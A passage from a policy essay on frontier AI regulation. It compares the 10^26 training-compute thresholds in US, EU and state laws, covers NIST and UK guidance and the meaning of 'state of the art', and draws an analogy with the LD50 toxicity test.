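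Legislators changed some of the companies' choices. They defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, whereas Anthropic's policy had described thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also left out the retesting intervals, such as Anthropic's interval of a fourfold increase in effective compute. Under the Code, companies choose when to run lighter tests during development but have to justify their choices. None of the three early frameworks included such a justification.

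### The 10^26 trigger

One early number, a training threshold of 10^26 operations, became law almost unchanged. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than that many operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and to share the results of its safety tests. The order directed the Commerce Department to define proper technical conditions and used 10^26 as a placeholder until then, as Anthropic had done with its five autonomy tasks a month earlier. No model publicly known at the time had passed the threshold, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

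| Rule | Trigger |
|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Over 10^25, as a presumption |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in training cost |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Over 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Over 10^26 |

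According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill also had a $100 million cost test, which lawmakers dropped in favour of California's definition. The original bill covered some models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't mention distilled models. Matching California made the law simpler for companies but removed a provision aimed at a real gap.

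On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If he counted every operation the statutes count, those models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Anthropic is probably still covered. A developer qualifies once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" implies that at least one Claude model is above it. But the main duties apply model by model. The company's framework has to cover its frontier models, and a new model needs a public report only if it is a frontier model. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its smaller models, but these laws would not require it to continue.

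Later training counts towards the total in all three states, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act's explanatory text also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Some invented cases show how the rules differ:

| Model | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained with 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same model after another 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 |
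| A better model, trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| A small model trained with 8 × 10^24 on a larger one's outputs | Only if producing those outputs took more than 2 × 10^24 | No |

Given Kaplan's statement, the third case is realistic. A company could have to report on the second model but not on the more capable third one. California's whistleblower protection is broader than the law's other duties because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes. Illinois limits its whistleblower protection to frontier models, and New York has none.

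In 2023, companies' frameworks partly addressed this problem by measuring *effective* compute, which accounts for improvements in methods, while the laws count raw operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below even the EU's threshold. But effective compute depends on a company's own estimate of how much its methods have improved, so it would be an awkward basis for a fine.

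Raw compute is a simple measure, and a company can estimate it before training starts. California's Department of Technology has to consider both of these advantages when it reviews the definitions each year, along with whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Kaplan's statement is also relevant to verification, because he wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If analysts have been overestimating training compute, such forecasts may also be too high.

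The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must take into account similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, which is sensible for companies but favours keeping a number that others already use. The department can only recommend changes, and if California's legislature did change the figure, New York and Illinois would still have the old one until they amended their own laws. The EU's rule is easier to correct because the Commission can change the number itself and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

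### Guidance without legal force

Official guidance could fill in what the statutes leave open. All three statutes require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so nonbinding guidance can still become part of a binding framework.

In the United States this work fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre. NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The document follows much the same order as the company frameworks: anticipate the threats, plan how much risk to accept, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure the risk is under control before release. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to what people could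 already do, which the 2024 biology studies were designed to measure.

NIST followed this in January 2026 with draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, covering how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, run it properly, and analyse and report the results. The guidance was needed because Reed and colleagues had often found these basics missing. But it covers the kind of test companies already used most. NIST might have done more to improve the evidence on biology if it had begun with trials involving people, where the methods are least settled, though it would have had less experience to draw on.

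Britain's AISI went further, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that AI progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk, especially because dangers now appear during development. It offered to help companies develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements, and it had little power to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

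Governments are also agreeing on shared methods. In July 2026 a network of ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A common method would make results easier to compare across countries, but it would be harder to change than any one institute's method.

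### Who decides what is state of the art?

A legal duty to follow the state of the art may require the leading AI companies to do only what they already do. The companies have the models, much of the expertise and most of the test results, so an official who wants to know what good testing looks like will naturally look to the leading ones. The duty might even let standards fall, because if the most careful company stops using an expensive kind of test, a competitor can argue that the test is no longer part of the state of the art.

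The reply is that exact rules would have been worse. A law that copied the best practice of September 2023 would still require companies to run five autonomy tasks that their models can now complete easily, and to use a safety buffer that Anthropic later admitted the science could not support. Under a flexible term, a better test can become the expected one without a new law. Companies, METR, universities and government institutes can all advance the state of the art. The Code also says that more efficient methods with equal or better results deserve consideration for wider use.

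I think the wording matters because "state of the art" can refer to the best method anyone has demonstrated, even if few use it. The American laws mention "industry-consensus best practices", which by definition excludes whatever most companies have declined to do. Full elicitation has been demonstrated, but only seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared had promised it, which is hardly a consensus.

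California's law came out of the policy report in which Bommasani and colleagues warned about path dependence. The California Legislature's own analysis calls the law "very light-touch". Scott Singer, who also worked on the report, was the lead writer of a follow-up from the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (2026). *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. It recommends using the law to collect evidence for better rules later. Still, it expects California's first decisions, such as how detailed a framework has to be, to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

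The spread to other states has made those decisions harder to reverse. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists wanted matching state laws as a "de facto" national standard. Each state that adopts the template makes it more convenient for the next, which is close to Arthur's mechanism. A federal law could still override these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described the California and New York laws as potential prime targets of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI rules.

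Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments setting the safety standards. It says governments "need not build this capacity from scratch" and should build on practices already emerging in industry. The proposal would give officials far more power than the state laws do. It would also suit Microsoft, which already has a framework and staff who know the existing methods. Officials would need enough expertise of their own to recognise a weak industry test and reject it.

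### A toxicity test that lasted 75 years

The LD50 in toxicology, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, has a similar history. The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced it in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927) to compare batches of drugs such as digitalis and insulin, whose strength varied. He chose half, as METR later did for its time horizon, because the midpoint is easiest to estimate.

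Regulators then adopted the test for a different purpose, sorting chemicals by how poisonous they are, which needs much less precision. Under the EU's old rules, a substance was "toxic" if its oral LD50 was between 25 and 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a rough test put the figure between 40 and 90, killing more animals to narrow it down would not change the label.

By the early 1980s toxicologists were openly criticising the LD50 test, which often used dozens of animals and gave different results in different laboratories. Yet in 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, made it an official guideline, and members agreed to accept one another's data from tests that followed such guidelines. A company that wanted to sell a chemical in many countries therefore had good reason to run the test everyone recognised. Regulators could also compare new results with the many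 LD50 figures they already had, and laws defined the danger classes in the same units.

British toxicologists proposed an alternative to the LD50 test in 1984. In their fixed-dose procedure, testers give a few animals one of several set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning, so no animal has to die. The OECD accepted the procedure in 1992 and added two other methods that use fewer animals later that decade, but it did not delete the old guideline until 2002. The new tests could place a chemical in the existing toxicity classes, so regulators did not have to rewrite their labels or discard their records. Those classes still use LD50 values. Pressure over animal welfare also helped bring about the change, whereas AI testing causes no equally visible harm that would mobilise people.

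AI question sets may be easier to replace than the LD50 toxicity test, because models improve until the questions are too easy to be useful, whereas poisons don't change. The 10^26 training-compute threshold is more like the LD50, since it still produces a clear result whether or not that result reflects danger.

### A hazard scale set by government

Governments could define the levels of danger themselves instead of building on company frameworks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on directly, and recommended using them to help set capability thresholds. Governments had already agreed at Seoul to work towards shared thresholds.

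A common scale for AI would have a precedent in the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous germs, on which Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels. Every company would rate a model able to copy itself across rented servers as equally dangerous, which was not the case under the first three frameworks. A common scale would also stop a company from redefining a threshold as its models approached it.

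Setting the levels in law would not produce better evidence. Officials would face the same ambiguous results, and they might revise a bad level even more slowly than companies do. The LD50 suggests that the law could limit that risk by defining each level by what people could do with the model and leaving the choice of test open. A better test could then replace a worse one without a change in the law, but someone would still have to decide which tests count. Chemical companies usually ran and paid for their own toxicity tests, but they followed a protocol that governments had agreed on, which specified even the number of animals at each dose.
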